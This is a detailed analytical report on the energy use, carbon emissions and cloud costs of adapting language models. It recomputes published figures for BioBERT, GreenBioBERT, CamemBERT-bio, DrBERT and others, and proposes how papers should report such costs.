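A finished model keeps using electricity for as long as people use it. Morrison and colleagues simulated this use by sending 2,400 prompts from real chats to models on a single H100. The prompts averaged roughly 240 tokens and the answers 210. When all the prompts arrived at once, so that the chip could process many together, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 used 7.5 kWh per million requests. When they arrived at one a second, it used 149 kWh for the same number, about 20 times as much.

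Training uses 202 kWh of GPU energy in the example, and a model of this size would use the same amount to serve between 1.4 million and 27 million requests. Lakim and colleagues estimate that Noor would use as much energy generating 3 billion tokens as it took to train. At their rate of 26 joules per token, 3 billion tokens would match the training energy of only the largest model, and matching all four models would take about 5.8 billion tokens.

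Most of this electricity isn't a consequence of adaptation, because people would have asked some other model the same questions. What counts is the difference between the adapted model and the one it replaces. If the adapted model uses less energy per query, the training eventually pays for itself:

Queries needed = extra training energy ÷ energy saved per query

If the adapted 8-billion-parameter model performs as well as an unadapted model nearly twice its size, as the German medical model almost did, the measurements for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models give a rough idea of the saving. Both figures in the division cover only GPU electricity.

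| Requests to one H100 | 7B (kWh per million) | 13B (kWh per million) | Saving (kWh per million) | Requests to recover 202 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 7.5 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32 million |
| 8 a second | 20 | 24 | 3.3 | 61 million |
| 1 a second | 149 | 161 | 12 | 17 million |

At one request a second, the smaller model takes 200 days to save as much energy as adapting it used. A hospital department with 10,000 questions a day would need almost five years, and would probably have replaced the model by then. The smaller model saves 45% of the energy on a busy GPU but only 7% on a mostly idle one, because an idle GPU draws similar power whichever model is loaded. Sharing the GPU with other departments would therefore save more energy than adaptation does.

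The extra training energy should include trial runs, so a project that used twice the energy of its final run needs twice as many queries to break even as the final run alone would. The adapted model never breaks even if it saves no energy per query, which can happen when reinforcement learning has taught it to write much longer answers. The same division can compare two ways of adapting one model, such as those used for BioBERT and the cheaper GreenBioBERT, if the one that needs more energy for training needs less for each query.

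### Dividing up the base model's footprint

The example starts from a model that somebody else trained. Morrison and colleagues list emissions of 420 tonnes for Llama 3.1 8B, 3,000 times the 140 kg for adapting a model of that size. The three main ways to treat these earlier emissions are to leave them out, divide them equally among the models built on the base, or divide them in proportion to how much people use each model. The choice matters a lot for Olmo 3, whose two 32-billion-parameter versions share a base with 503 tonnes of emissions.

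| Treatment of the shared base | Reasoning version (tonnes) | Instruction version (tonnes) | Sum (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 33 | 2 | 35 |
| Half to each | 284 | 253 | 537 |
| By use, if the reasoning version handles 20% of tokens | 133 | 404 | 537 |
| All of it to each | 536 | 505 | 1,040 |

Attributing all of a base model's training to each version counts that training more than once. Denain and Wu count it only once in their totals, even when a company has also released a fine-tuned version.

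Equal shares are easy to calculate, but they shrink as people publish more models. If Llama 3.1 8B had 1,000 derivatives, each would receive 420 kg, three times the example's own emissions. With 10,000, each would receive 42 kg. An abandoned experiment also receives as much as a product with a million users. Dividing emissions by use is fairer in principle, but nobody knows how many tokens all the copies of an open model process.

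When deciding whether to adapt an existing model, it is right to leave out the emissions from training it, since they have already happened. Leaving them out is less convincing when assigning responsibility, because developers release open models partly so that others will build on them, and would have less reason to train the next one if nobody did. The most useful report gives the emissions of the adaptation itself, names the base model and quotes its published footprint separately, so that readers can decide how much of the base model's footprint to count.

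### Tracking derivatives

In *Position*, first posted in January 2026, Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues want developers to record such figures for every derivative so that others can add them up. Under their proposal, Data and Impact Accounting, each model's page would list its base model, hardware, GPU-hours, energy, emissions and water use, and explain how its developers obtained the numbers. A public dashboard would total the figures for each family of models. Raza and colleagues checked ten model pages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Four of the five pages for base models gave emissions, but none of the five for derivatives gave any environmental figure. However, at least three of those derivatives were compressed copies of existing models, and such copies generally take little computation to make.

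Their case rests on the claim that many small runs can add up to more than the original training. For Llama 3, they cite 146 documented derivatives at 1 to 500 GPU-hours each and conclude that the total is between 0.5 and 3 times the base model's 7.7 million GPU-hours. The arithmetic doesn't support this. Even if all 146 took 500 GPU-hours, they would total 73,000, or about 1% of the base model's training. Reaching half would take 7,700 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each. There may be that many undocumented ones, particularly if failed runs are included, but nobody has counted them. They also have no data to support their forecast that reporting could cut redundant computation by 15% to 30%.

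Raza and colleagues answer several objections. Some people expect more efficient chips and methods to solve the problem, but Raza and colleagues reply that cheaper training also encourages more of it. Others point out that data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, to which they reply that AI's share of that use is growing quickly. Another objection is that paperwork would discourage small teams. The proposal deals with this one well, because reporting would be voluntary, rough estimates would be acceptable, and the form should take less than five minutes to fill in.

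They have a weaker answer to the objection that developers would report inaccurate figures. They say imperfect figures are better than none. Their own sample report has this problem. It gives 1.76 kWh for four hours of fine-tuning on one A100 and labels the figure as measured with CodeCarbon, but the figure is the chip's rated 400 watts multiplied by four hours and a PUE of 1.1, with nothing for the rest of the server. They also concede that disclosure alone won't overcome the commercial reasons to train more models. For someone deciding whether to adapt a model, the likelier benefit of disclosure is finding out that another team has already published a suitable one.

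## A published comparison recomputed: BioBERT and GreenBioBERT

BioBERT and GreenBioBERT both adapt the general model BERT to biomedical text. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *BioBERT*, continued BERT's pretraining for more than ten days on eight V100 GPUs. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2020), in *Inexpensive Domain Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models*, left almost all of BERT unchanged and added vectors for biomedical words, which took 12 hours without a GPU. They reported that GreenBioBERT recovered 61% to 70% of BioBERT's gain in accuracy over BERT, with 5% of BioBERT's CO2 emissions and 2% of its cloud cost. The gap in cost is certainly large, but the 5% depends on two power figures, neither of which seems to have been measured on the hardware used.

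### Adding words instead of continuing pretraining

BioBERT's training text contained 4.5 billion words of abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and 13.5 billion words of full articles. Lee and colleagues trained version 1.0 for 470,000 steps of 98,304 tokens each, or about 46 billion tokens. They trained version 1.1 for a million steps on the abstracts alone, which took nearly 23 days.

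BERT has a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers. It splits any other word into fragments, so "dementia" becomes "dem", "ent" and "ia". Poerner and colleagues gave such words vectors of their own. They ran Word2Vec, an older and much simpler program that learns one vector per word from the words around it, on the same kinds of text that Lee and colleagues had used. Word2Vec's vectors aren't compatible with BERT's, so Poerner and colleagues took the words that both vocabularies contained and fitted a matrix W to convert one kind into the other:

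W = the matrix that minimises the sum, over all shared words, of ‖W × Word2Vec vector − BERT vector‖²

They then multiplied the Word2Vec vectors of the remaining words by W and added the results to BERT's vocabulary. In an early attempt they also replaced BERT's own vectors, and accuracy fell, presumably because Word2Vec represents grammatical words such as "of" poorly. When they added the Word2Vec vectors without multiplying them by W, or added random vectors instead, scores dropped by between 0.5 and 4.9 points, depending on the task.

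BERT's word fragments can still be useful clues. In one of the test datasets, 82% of the words ending in "-ia" belong to the name of a disease, though "euthymia", which means a normal mood, does not. GreenBioBERT therefore processes each test sentence twice, once with the new whole-word vectors and once with the fragments, and averages the two outputs, which doubles the computation needed to run the model.

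### How much accuracy it recovered

All eight tasks involve finding names in biomedical text. The table gives F1 scores, and those for BERT and BioBERT come from Lee and colleagues.

| Task | Names to find | BERT | GreenBioBERT | BioBERT v1.0 | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR-disease | Diseases | 82.4 | 85.1 | 86.6 | 64% |
| NCBI-disease | Diseases | 85.6 | 85.9 | 89.4 | 8% |
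| BC5CDR-chem | Chemicals | 91.2 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 84% |
| BC4CHEMD | Chemicals | 90.0 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 89% |
| BC2GM | Genes and proteins | 81.8 | 83.5 | 84.4 | 64% |
| JNLPBA | Genes and proteins | 74.9 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 74% |
| LINNAEUS | Species | 87.6 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 33% |
| Species-800 | Species | 71.6 | 74.3 | 75.3 | 73% |
| Average | | 83.2 | 84.8 | 86.0 | 61% |

GreenBioBERT beat BERT on every task, but it recovered between 8% and 89% of BioBERT v1.0's gain over BERT, depending on the task. The 61% is the average of the eight percentages. The 70% is the same average for BioBERT v1.1, but the two species tasks inflate it because GreenBioBERT outscored v1.1 on them, recovering 116% and 110% of the gain. Calculating the share from average scores instead gives 58% for v1.0 and 60% for v1.1, which is a safer summary.

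Part of the gain also came from tuning. In an earlier draft, Poerner and colleagues fine-tuned with default settings because they lacked the resources for a large search, and they recovered 50% to 58% of BioBERT's F1 improvement over BERT. For the final paper, they searched for the best settings on each task. That search probably explains most of the rise to 61–70%, but the estimate of 5% of BioBERT's carbon footprint doesn't include the energy it used.

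### Reproducing the published costs

Poerner and colleagues used the equations from Strubell and colleagues, with a PUE of 1.58 and 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

| Model | Hardware listed | Watts | Hours | kWh, with overhead | CO2 (lb) | Cloud cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT v1.0 | 8 V100 GPUs | 1,505 | 240 | 571 | 544 | $1,421–$4,762 |
| BioBERT v1.1 | 8 V100 GPUs | 1,505 | 552 | 1,313 | 1,252 | $3,268–$10,952 |
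| GreenBioBERT | 12 Intel Xeon E7-8857 CPUs | 1,560 | 12 | 30 | 28 | $16–$76 |
| GreenCovidSQuADBERT | 12 Intel Xeon E7-8857 CPUs | 1,560 | 24 | 59 | 56 | $32–$152 |

The arithmetic is correct:

BioBERT v1.0: 1,505 W × 240 h × 1.58 × 0.954 ÷ 1000 = 544 lb, or 247 kg

GreenBioBERT: 1,560 W × 12 h × 1.58 × 0.954 ÷ 1000 = 28 lb, or 13 kg

Both lines use the same data-centre overhead and carbon intensity of electricity, so these cancel out of the ratio. Errors in either assumption therefore don't affect the 5%, as long as the true values were similar for both models. They may not have been, since Lee and colleagues used the computing platform of Naver, a Korean company, while Poerner and colleagues worked in Munich. The two wattages are also nearly equal, so the 5% is roughly 12 hours divided by 240.

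The 240-hour figure is slightly low. Version 1.1 took about 23 days for a million steps. At that speed, the 470,000 steps of v1.0 would take about 259 hours, which raises the estimate of its emissions to 588 pounds.

BioBERT's cloud cost is based on 1,920 GPU-hours (8 GPUs for 240 hours) at the hourly V100 prices of $0.74 and $2.48 that Strubell and colleagues used. Google didn't rent out a machine like the one that produced GreenBioBERT, so Poerner and colleagues used the price of a much larger one as an upper bound. It had 40 virtual processors and 961 gigabytes of memory, while their job needed about 30 gigabytes. At an assumed 5 cents per core-hour, 12 cores for 12 hours would cost about $7. The claim that GreenBioBERT's cloud cost was 2% of BioBERT's is therefore cautious, and even the published figures give 1.1% to 1.6%.

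GreenCovidSQuADBERT, in the last row, applies the same method to a model that answers questions about Covid-19. Training on 94 gigabytes of biomedical text took 24 hours. Using only 2 gigabytes of papers about coronaviruses took less than an hour, which would cut emissions from 56 pounds to at most 2.4. The F1 score was practically the same (60.1 instead of 60.2, up from 58.2 before adaptation).

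### Where the wattages came from

BioBERT's 1,505 watts is one eighth of the 12,041.51 watts that Strubell and colleagues estimated for BERT's 64 V100s by scaling up from a Titan X, so neither figure comes from measuring a V100. Dividing by eight introduces another small error, because the result includes only an eighth of a host computer, while a server with eight V100s has a whole one.

Patterson and colleagues measured 325 watts per V100, including the host, on other models. At that rate, the eight GPUs draw 2,600 watts, and BioBERT v1.0's carbon footprint comes to 941 pounds (427 kg). GreenBioBERT's footprint then falls from 5.2% to 3.0% of BioBERT's.

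GreenBioBERT's figure of 1,560 watts appears to be the rated power of one CPU, 130 watts, multiplied by the 12 CPUs listed. AskGeek's *Intel Xeon E7-8857 v2 processor review* gives 130 watts for that model, and Intel's list of the same processor family gives 130 watts for a chip with the same clock speed and number of cores.

But each of these chips has 12 cores, and job schedulers and operating systems often call a core a CPU. "12 CPUs" may therefore mean one chip. Several details favour this reading:

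- According to AskGeek, a single machine can hold at most eight of these chips.
- Word2Vec runs 12 threads unless the user asks for another number, as a copy of its source code posted by jasonwbw (2014), in *Tomas Mikolov's "Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents" code*, shows. Poerner and colleagues say that they changed only the vector size. Twelve threads would occupy every core of one chip, but only 12 of the 144 cores on twelve chips.
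- A cloud machine with 40 virtual processors makes sense as an upper bound for a job on 12 cores. It would be far too small to be one for a job on 144.

If GreenBioBERT used one chip at 130 watts, its emissions would be 2.4 pounds, about 1 kg, which is 0.4% of the published BioBERT figure. This is too low for the whole machine because it leaves out memory, fans and power supplies. If those drew another 300 watts, the run would emit 7.8 pounds. The paper doesn't say how many chips there were, though Poerner and colleagues could easily clarify this. If they did count cores as chips, they overstated their method's footprint roughly twelvefold, or about fourfold with the extra 300 watts.

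### Fine-tuning and the search for settings

Both BioBERT and GreenBioBERT must be fine-tuned on labelled sentences before they can find names, but the published table leaves out that work. The omission matters much more for GreenBioBERT, because fine-tuning is a larger addition relative to its 12 hours on CPUs than to BioBERT's ten days on eight GPUs.

Poerner and colleagues tried up to 12 combinations of batch size and learning rate per task, with 100 passes through the training data in each run. In tests by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning BERT to find names in news text took 0.00049 kWh per 1,000 sentences processed. If a biomedical task has 10,000 training sentences, one fine-tuning run processes a million sentences and takes about 0.5 kWh, so 12 trials plus a final run take 6.4 kWh. Based on the published wattages, adaptation used 18.7 kWh for GreenBioBERT and 361 kWh for BioBERT, before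 data centre overhead. Adding 6.4 kWh to each raises GreenBioBERT's energy use from 5% to 7% of BioBERT's.

The paper's own experiments involved more work than that. Each model went through 90 combinations in total across eight tasks (two tasks ran out of GPU memory at the largest batch size), then eight final runs per task to average out chance. On the same assumption, those 154 runs used about 75 kWh, four times as much as adapting the model, and including them for both models raises the share to 21%. A user who wants one working model for one task wouldn't repeat the final run eight times, so 7% is the better guide for them.

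A more recent project shows that the search can become much larger than all the other work. Panahi adapted several models with LoRA and tested them on the same eight tasks and four others. Panahi reported 1.16 kg for 12 hours on one A100, assuming the average carbon intensity of European electricity. With the PUE and carbon intensity of Strubell and colleagues, this would be 3.3 kg, a quarter of GreenBioBERT's published 13 kg, even though this was continued pretraining on a GPU. The figure is lower mainly because Panahi used only 90 million tokens of text.

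Panahi also reports a search over more than 3,000 configurations that took about 12,000 A100-hours. The method used to calculate the 1.16 kg gives 1.2 tonnes for those hours, about a thousand times as much. The total is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because it implies four hours per configuration when a typical fine-tuning run took three to six minutes. Perhaps many trials also repeated the four-hour pretraining stage. At three to six minutes each, 3,000 runs would take 150 to 300 hours and emit 15 to 29 kg, which is still more than ten times the footprint in the paper's abstract.

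### When the second pass uses up the saving

GreenBioBERT saves energy in training and then spends some of it on every sentence, because it runs the model twice. The same break-even division used for adapted models applies here. Wang and colleagues measured 0.000808 kWh per 1,000 sentences for a BERT model finding names, so that is roughly the cost of the extra pass:

Energy saved in adaptation: 361 − 19 = about 343 kWh

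Break-even: 343 kWh ÷ 0.000808 kWh per 1,000 sentences = about 420 million sentences

According to Lee and colleagues, more than 3,000 new biomedical articles appear every day. A laboratory that processed every new abstract, at ten sentences each, would need about 38 years to reach 420 million sentences. But the 18 billion words used to train BioBERT make 720 million sentences at 25 words each, so processing that whole archive once would more than use up the saving.

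That result depends on running sentences through the GPU one at a time, as Wang and colleagues did, which is inefficient. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as using the model, but their fine-tuning figure of 0.00049 kWh is lower than their figure for use because fine-tuning handled 32 sentences at once. If using the model in batches takes a third of the fine-tuning energy, the break-even point moves to about 2.1 billion sentences. Anyone processing an entire archive would use batches, so GreenBioBERT would probably still use less energy overall. At 325 watts per V100, the saving is larger, and the break-even point is about 750 million sentences even when they are run one at a time.

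### Comparing the models at equal accuracy

The 5% figure compares GreenBioBERT, which scores 84.8 on average, with BioBERT, which scores 86.0. The last points of accuracy often take the most compute, so some of BioBERT's extra compute went toward its higher score.

Lee and colleagues also published results for a shorter run of 200,000 steps on PubMed abstracts alone. Its average over the same eight tasks is 84.7, almost identical to GreenBioBERT's, though the two differ on individual tasks. The shorter run has 43% of BioBERT v1.0's steps, each the same size, so it would have taken about 102 hours and emitted 232 pounds. The table combines this comparison with the uncertainty about power.

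| BioBERT's GPUs | GreenBioBERT's processors | GreenBioBERT's share of BioBERT v1.0's emissions | Share at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,505 W, as published | Twelve chips, as published | 5.2% | 12% |
| 1,505 W | One chip | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 2,600 W | Twelve chips | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| 2,600 W | One chip | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Adapting BERT with Word2Vec produced at most an eighth of BioBERT's emissions in every row, which supports the claim of a large gap. It doesn't establish the exact figure of 5%, since plausible inputs give anything from 0.3% to 12%. The claim about cloud cost is better supported, because both prices are explicit and GreenBioBERT's is an upper bound. At equal accuracy, GreenBioBERT's cloud cost rises to between 3% and 4% of BioBERT's.

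Lee and colleagues could match GreenBioBERT's accuracy by stopping BioBERT's training early, but nobody has shown that more Word2Vec training would match the full BioBERT. It seems unlikely, because GreenBioBERT's method changes BERT's vocabulary and leaves its deeper layers unchanged until fine-tuning. The cheaper method may therefore not be an option for someone who needs a score of 86. It also suits the task of finding names unusually well. Lee and colleagues also tested BioBERT on identifying relations between genes and diseases, where the meaning of the whole sentence matters more, but Poerner and colleagues did not test GreenBioBERT on that task.

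The ratio also goes out of date quickly. BioBERT v1.0 needed about 3 × 10^19 operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. If an H100 ran such a small model at an eighth of its peak speed, as with the smallest Romanian model, training would take about 69 GPU-hours, or under nine hours on eight GPUs. It would use about 72 kWh, including the servers and network, and cost roughly $310 at $4.50 per GPU-hour. GreenBioBERT's 18.7 kWh would be 26% of that energy, though a newer processor would reduce GreenBioBERT's energy use too. A laboratory today would be choosing between spending a few dollars and a few hundred, and the extra accuracy could easily be worth the difference.

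## When figures from different papers can be compared

Two teams could each train the 8-billion-parameter example on H100s, make no arithmetic mistakes and publish emissions figures that differ by a factor of 185. Some of that gap could be real, because Sweden's electricity is cleaner than Texas's. The rest would come from choices about what to count, which readers often can't see in the published total. The table shows how much each choice mattered in cases covered earlier.

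| What differs | Low and high cases | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Power figure for one H100 | 350 W (half of TDP) and 700 W (TDP) | 2 |
| Equipment counted | GPUs alone, and all computing equipment | 1.74 |
| PUE | 1.09 (Google) and 1.58 (2018 survey) | 1.45 |
| Grid | 0.036 kg per kWh (Sweden) and 0.7 kg (India) | 19 |
| Accounting basis | 0.080 kg net and 0.478 kg gross, at one Iowa site | 6 |
| Price type and date | $2.01 (spot, May 2026) and $11.06 (on demand, July 2026) | 5.5 |
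| Runs included | Final runs only, and all Olmo 3 training runs | 5.6 |
| Accuracy reached | BioBERT stopped at GreenBioBERT's score, and trained in full | 2.4 |

The factors multiply. Suppose the first team assumes 350 watts per GPU, adds nothing for servers or cooling, and trains in Sweden. Its 337 GPU-hours use 118 kWh, and it reports emissions of 4.2 kg. The second team measures 600 watts per GPU, multiplies by 1.74 for other equipment and by 1.2 for the building, trains in Texas, includes development runs at the Olmo 3 ratio, and reports 786 kg.

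In practice, the differences often partly cancel out. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimated training emissions for 292 models whose developers had published a figure, filling gaps in the data with industry or regional averages. About 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published figure, but about 18% differed by more than a factor of three. This level of agreement is reassuring for rough totals, but many of the published figures are probably estimates too, so it doesn't prove that either number is right.

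### Ratios between runs

The most reliable comparison is between two runs by one team on the same machines. PUE, carbon intensity and hourly price are then the same for both and cancel out of the ratio. If both runs also keep the chips about equally busy, power per chip cancels too, and the ratio depends only on how many hours each run took.

Dura, Jean and colleagues (2022), in *Learning structures of the French clinical language*, trained models on 21 million reports from Paris hospitals, using eight V100s each time. Continuing the pretraining of CamemBERT, a general French model, took 2 days, and training from scratch took 25. From-scratch training therefore emitted about 12.5 times as much, whatever the true wattage or carbon intensity. (The published figures of 10 and 110 kg give a ratio of 11, probably because of rounding.)

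Figures from different papers are much harder to compare when the hardware differs. Moving the 8-billion-parameter example from H100s to A100s multiplies its GPU-hours by 3.2 and its energy by about 1.8, but lowers its bill by about 10% at AWS's August 2026 prices. Comparing the two runs by GPU-hours would therefore greatly overstate the difference in energy and wrongly suggest that the A100 run cost more.

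Even what counts as one GPU can vary. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* counts each half of an AMD MI250X as a GPU and warns that an hour on one of these halves isn't comparable to an hour on an H100. Its summary table nevertheless adds both kinds of hours for a total of 13.2 million GPU-hours.

Reporting operations or tokens removes the chip's speed from the comparison. But a token isn't a fixed amount of text. Dura and colleagues found that the median hospital document took 1,724 tokens with CamemBERT's vocabulary, 15% more than the 1,500 it took with one built for clinical text. Operation counts depend on whether the researchers included attention and on whether LoRA froze most of the weights. Neither unit gives the energy used, which also depends on utilisation. A paper should report operations as well as GPU-hours, so that readers can calculate the utilisation and check that it is plausible.

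### CamemBERT-bio and its rivals

Touchent, Romary and de La Clergerie (2023) created CamemBERT-bio by continuing CamemBERT's pretraining on 413 million words of French biomedical text. They reported that two other French biomedical models, AliBERT and DrBERT, had emitted 10 and 32 times as much carbon as CamemBERT-bio. The last column below is calculated from their figures and their carbon intensity of 34 grams per kilowatt-hour.

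| Model | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | CO2e (kg) | Implied watts per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamemBERT-bio | 2 V100s, 39 hours | 78 | 0.8 | 300 |
| AliBERT | 48 A100s, 20 hours | 960 | 8.16 | 250 |
| DrBERT | 128 V100s, 20 hours | 2,560 | 26.11 | 300 |

All three totals are too low because they use only the chips' rated watts and leave out servers and cooling. The DrBERT ratio still holds because DrBERT and CamemBERT-bio both used V100s and the calculation assumes the same grid for both, so the ratio is 2,560 GPU-hours divided by 78, or about 33. The AliBERT ratio is less certain because Nvidia rates one version of the A100 at 250 watts and the version for large servers at 400. If AliBERT was trained on the 400-watt version, it emitted 13 kg, or 16 times as much as CamemBERT-bio.

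The 33-fold gap in GPU-hours between DrBERT and CamemBERT-bio is largely consistent with the difference in how much they were trained. *DrBERT* (Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues, 2023) reports 80,000 steps of 2.1 million tokens, or 168 billion tokens. CamemBERT-bio was trained for 50,000 steps of 256 sequences, or 6.6 billion tokens if each sequence held 512 tokens. DrBERT processed about 26 times as many tokens, and the rest of the gap probably reflects its lower efficiency on 128 GPUs.

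Labrak and colleagues' own emissions figure is 376 kg, more than 14 times what Touchent and colleagues attribute to DrBERT. Three differences account for all of it:

GPU-hours: 25,500 ÷ 2,560 = 10.0

Power: 259 W ÷ 300 W = 0.86

Carbon intensity: 57 g ÷ 34 g = 1.68

10.0 × 0.86 × 1.68 = 14.4

The 25,500 GPU-hours cover seven models and about 7,500 hours of debugging. Labrak and colleagues took their carbon intensity figure from a study of BLOOM, which ran on the same French supercomputer. A reader who compared the figures in the two teams' papers, 376 and 0.8, would conclude that DrBERT emitted 470 times as much as CamemBERT-bio.

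Touchent and colleagues use the 32-fold difference to argue for continued pretraining over training from scratch, but it is weak evidence here. Labrak and colleagues also tried continued pretraining, starting from CamemBERT and from PubMedBERT. They describe training every model for 20 hours on 128 GPUs, and seven such runs make 17,920 GPU-hours, close to the 18,000 they report. The two methods therefore took the same amount of computing in their experiments. The 33-fold gap measures how much longer one team trained than the other. The 12.5-fold gap that Dura and colleagues found is better evidence for continued pretraining, although they too chose how long to train each model.

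Accuracy doesn't settle the comparison either, because the papers' results differ. Labrak and colleagues, using 11 tests, found that continuing from CamemBERT gave poor results, as much as 32 points behind DrBERT on one test. Touchent and colleagues rescored the models on two tests and found CamemBERT-bio ahead on most measures, but DrBERT ahead on one that gives rare categories equal weight. The 0.8 kg figure also leaves out the training of CamemBERT itself, as *Adaptation of Biomedical and Clinical Pretrained Models to French Long Documents* (2024) points out, whereas DrBERT was trained from scratch.

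The same table shows that published emissions figures can be misleading even when the chip, country and method match. Dura and colleagues continued CamemBERT's pretraining for 384 V100-hours, 4.9 times as many as Touchent and colleagues, but reported 12.5 times the emissions. Both teams used the same web calculator. At 300 watts per chip, Dura and colleagues' figures imply a carbon intensity of about 80 grams per kilowatt-hour, more than double the 34 grams in the later paper.

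### Adaptive tokenization: $4.77 against $750

Sachidananda, Kessler and Lai (2021), in *Efficient Domain Adaptation of Language Models via Adaptive Tokenization*, adapted the general model RoBERTa by adding 10,000 entries to its vocabulary, with no further pretraining. RoBERTa splits "oboe" into "ob" and "oe". In writing about classical music, "ob" is followed by "oe" much more often than in general text, so the whole word is worth adding. They scored each sequence s as follows:

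R(s) = P_domain(s) × log(P_domain(s) ÷ P_general(s))

P(s) is the share of cases in which the opening pieces of s continue into the full sequence. Each new entry's vector starts as the average of its pieces' vectors. The work took 1 hour 17 minutes on a cloud machine with 64 virtual processors and cost $4.77. The continued pretraining of Gururangan and colleagues took 94 hours and cost $750.

The dollar ratio of 157 is larger than the time ratio of about 72 because the second machine rented for roughly twice as much per hour. Both prices are for capacity that the provider can't withdraw. Strubell and colleagues had used a pre-emptible rate of $2.40 an hour for the same type of chip. At that rate, pretraining would have cost $226, so mixing price types would have cut the ratio to 47.

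The times are less reliable than the prices. Sachidananda and colleagues worked with 2.1 billion tokens and scaled the resulting time up to the 8.1 billion used for pretraining, and they consider the scaled figure an overestimate. They also left out the time spent counting sequences in general text, which they had done beforehand. This is reasonable for a team that already has those counts from an earlier domain, but it understates the cost of adapting a model to the first one. Their conclusion gives a speed-up of 38 times and doesn't explain why this differs from 72.

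They don't estimate emissions for either method. They cite Strubell and colleagues' figure of about 1,500 pounds of CO2 for pretraining BERT, and wrongly state that continued pretraining has a similar budget. The BERT run took 5,069 V100-hours. The continued pretraining ran for 94 hours on one TPU v3 unit, at $8 an hour. The unit has four chips, and at 283 watts each they would have used 106 kWh. With the same overhead and carbon intensity as the BERT estimate, that is 160 pounds of CO2, about a ninth of the figure cited. The other method still appears to use very little energy. If its 64-processor machine drew 400 watts, it used about 0.5 kWh, or one two-hundredth as much as continued pretraining.

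The accuracy claim needs more caution. Sachidananda and colleagues report that their method provides over 97% of the benefit of continued pretraining, based on the total gains across six tasks. On one of them, detecting politically extreme news articles, their method gained 6.5 points and pretraining gained 1.6. That test has only 65 articles, and scores varied by several points between repeated runs. On the other five tasks, their method recovers 72% of the gain from pretraining. On one of these, about why papers cite each other, it gained 7.1 points while pretraining gained 12.4.

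### Putting two papers on one footing

The checks above follow the same order and work for most pairs of papers:

1. Decide which runs to compare, usually the final run of each project, and remove everything else from both totals.
2. Find the exact chip and the processor-hours, and check them against the number of tokens and parameters if the papers give them.
3. Divide the published emissions by carbon intensity, PUE and processor-hours to recover the assumed watts.
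4. Replace those watts with a low and a high estimate that cover the same equipment in both cases.
5. Apply one PUE, one carbon intensity and, for costs, one dated price list.
6. Compare the models on the same test. If one scores higher, look for an earlier checkpoint with a matching score.
7. Divide the low estimate for one run by the high estimate for the other, then the reverse, to get a range.

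Two recent medical projects are a good test case. Staniek and colleagues (2025) and Sudhi and colleagues (2026) both used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU. Staniek and colleagues trained for 60 hours on an A100 and reported 35 kWh and 14 kg of emissions. Sudhi and colleagues trained for 3.0 hours on an A40 and reported 1.072 kWh. They don't convert this into emissions, but the total would be 0.41 kg, using their carbon intensity of 328 grams per kWh and the PUE of about 1.16 implied by their other results. On these figures, the first run emitted 34 times as much as the second.

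The two energy figures cover different things. The figure from Staniek and colleagues starts from rated power and includes cooling. Sudhi and colleagues used CodeCarbon without adding cooling, and it estimated the processors' power with this formula:

Processor watts = 450 × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)

The load runs from 0 to 1, so even idle processors count as 45 watts.

CodeCarbon's readings were 5% to 30% too low when checked against external meters, so the A40 machine probably used between 1.1 and 1.5 kWh. For the A100, a low estimate of 350 watts, plus a quarter for the host, gives 26 kWh. A high estimate of 400 watts, multiplied by the whole-server factor of 1.53, gives 37 kWh. The last row below applies the Texas site's PUE of 1.2 and carbon intensity of 0.332 kg per kWh to both.

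| | Staniek and colleagues | Sudhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 60 (A100) | 3.0 (A40) |
| Published energy | 35 kWh, with cooling | 1.072 kWh, without cooling |
| Energy for the whole machine | 26–37 kWh | 1.1–1.5 kWh |
| Emissions on a common basis | 10–15 kg | 0.45–0.61 kg |

On a common basis, the first run therefore emitted 17 to 33 times as much as the second. But the A100 has about twice the A40's peak speed, so at equal utilisation the first run did roughly 40 times as much arithmetic and used less energy per operation.

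Step 6 fails for this pair because one model learned to calculate organ-failure scores and the other to answer medical exam questions, so there is no common test on which to match them. The range describes only energy use, so someone choosing between the two training methods would also need both models tested on the same task.

### What papers should report, and what developers disclose

Most of this work would be unnecessary if each paper included a few more details. For the 8-billion-parameter example, the paper could report that training took one pass over 10 billion tokens, with 337 hours on H100 SXM chips for the final run and 674 for the whole project. It could give power as 600 watts per GPU, read through NVML and multiplied by 1.74 for other equipment, along with a PUE of 1.2 and a location-based carbon intensity of 0.332 kg per kilowatt-hour. It could also list the on-demand price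 of $4.50 per GPU-hour in November 2026. Test scores from several points in training would let others compare models at equal accuracy.

Few developers publish anything close to this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on disclosure, found that only IBM and Writer gave the energy used for their final training run. They were also the only two to disclose their total computation, including research and development. Among the big American technology companies, only Meta published any environmental information about its model.

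According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Meta assumed in its reports on the first three generations of Llama that GPUs drew full power throughout training, but it changed how it treated carbon intensity from one report to the next. Comparing Llama generations therefore also requires recalculating their emissions.

Disclosure is even rarer among the models that smaller teams publish. *Hugging Carbon* found an emissions entry for only 2,422 of the more than two million model repositories on Hugging Face, and further details for fewer than 200. Eimler and colleagues read all 396 papers from a 2025 conference on AI in education. Language models featured in 257 of them, but only 85 papers gave any information about the computing resources used, even counting those that just named the hardware.

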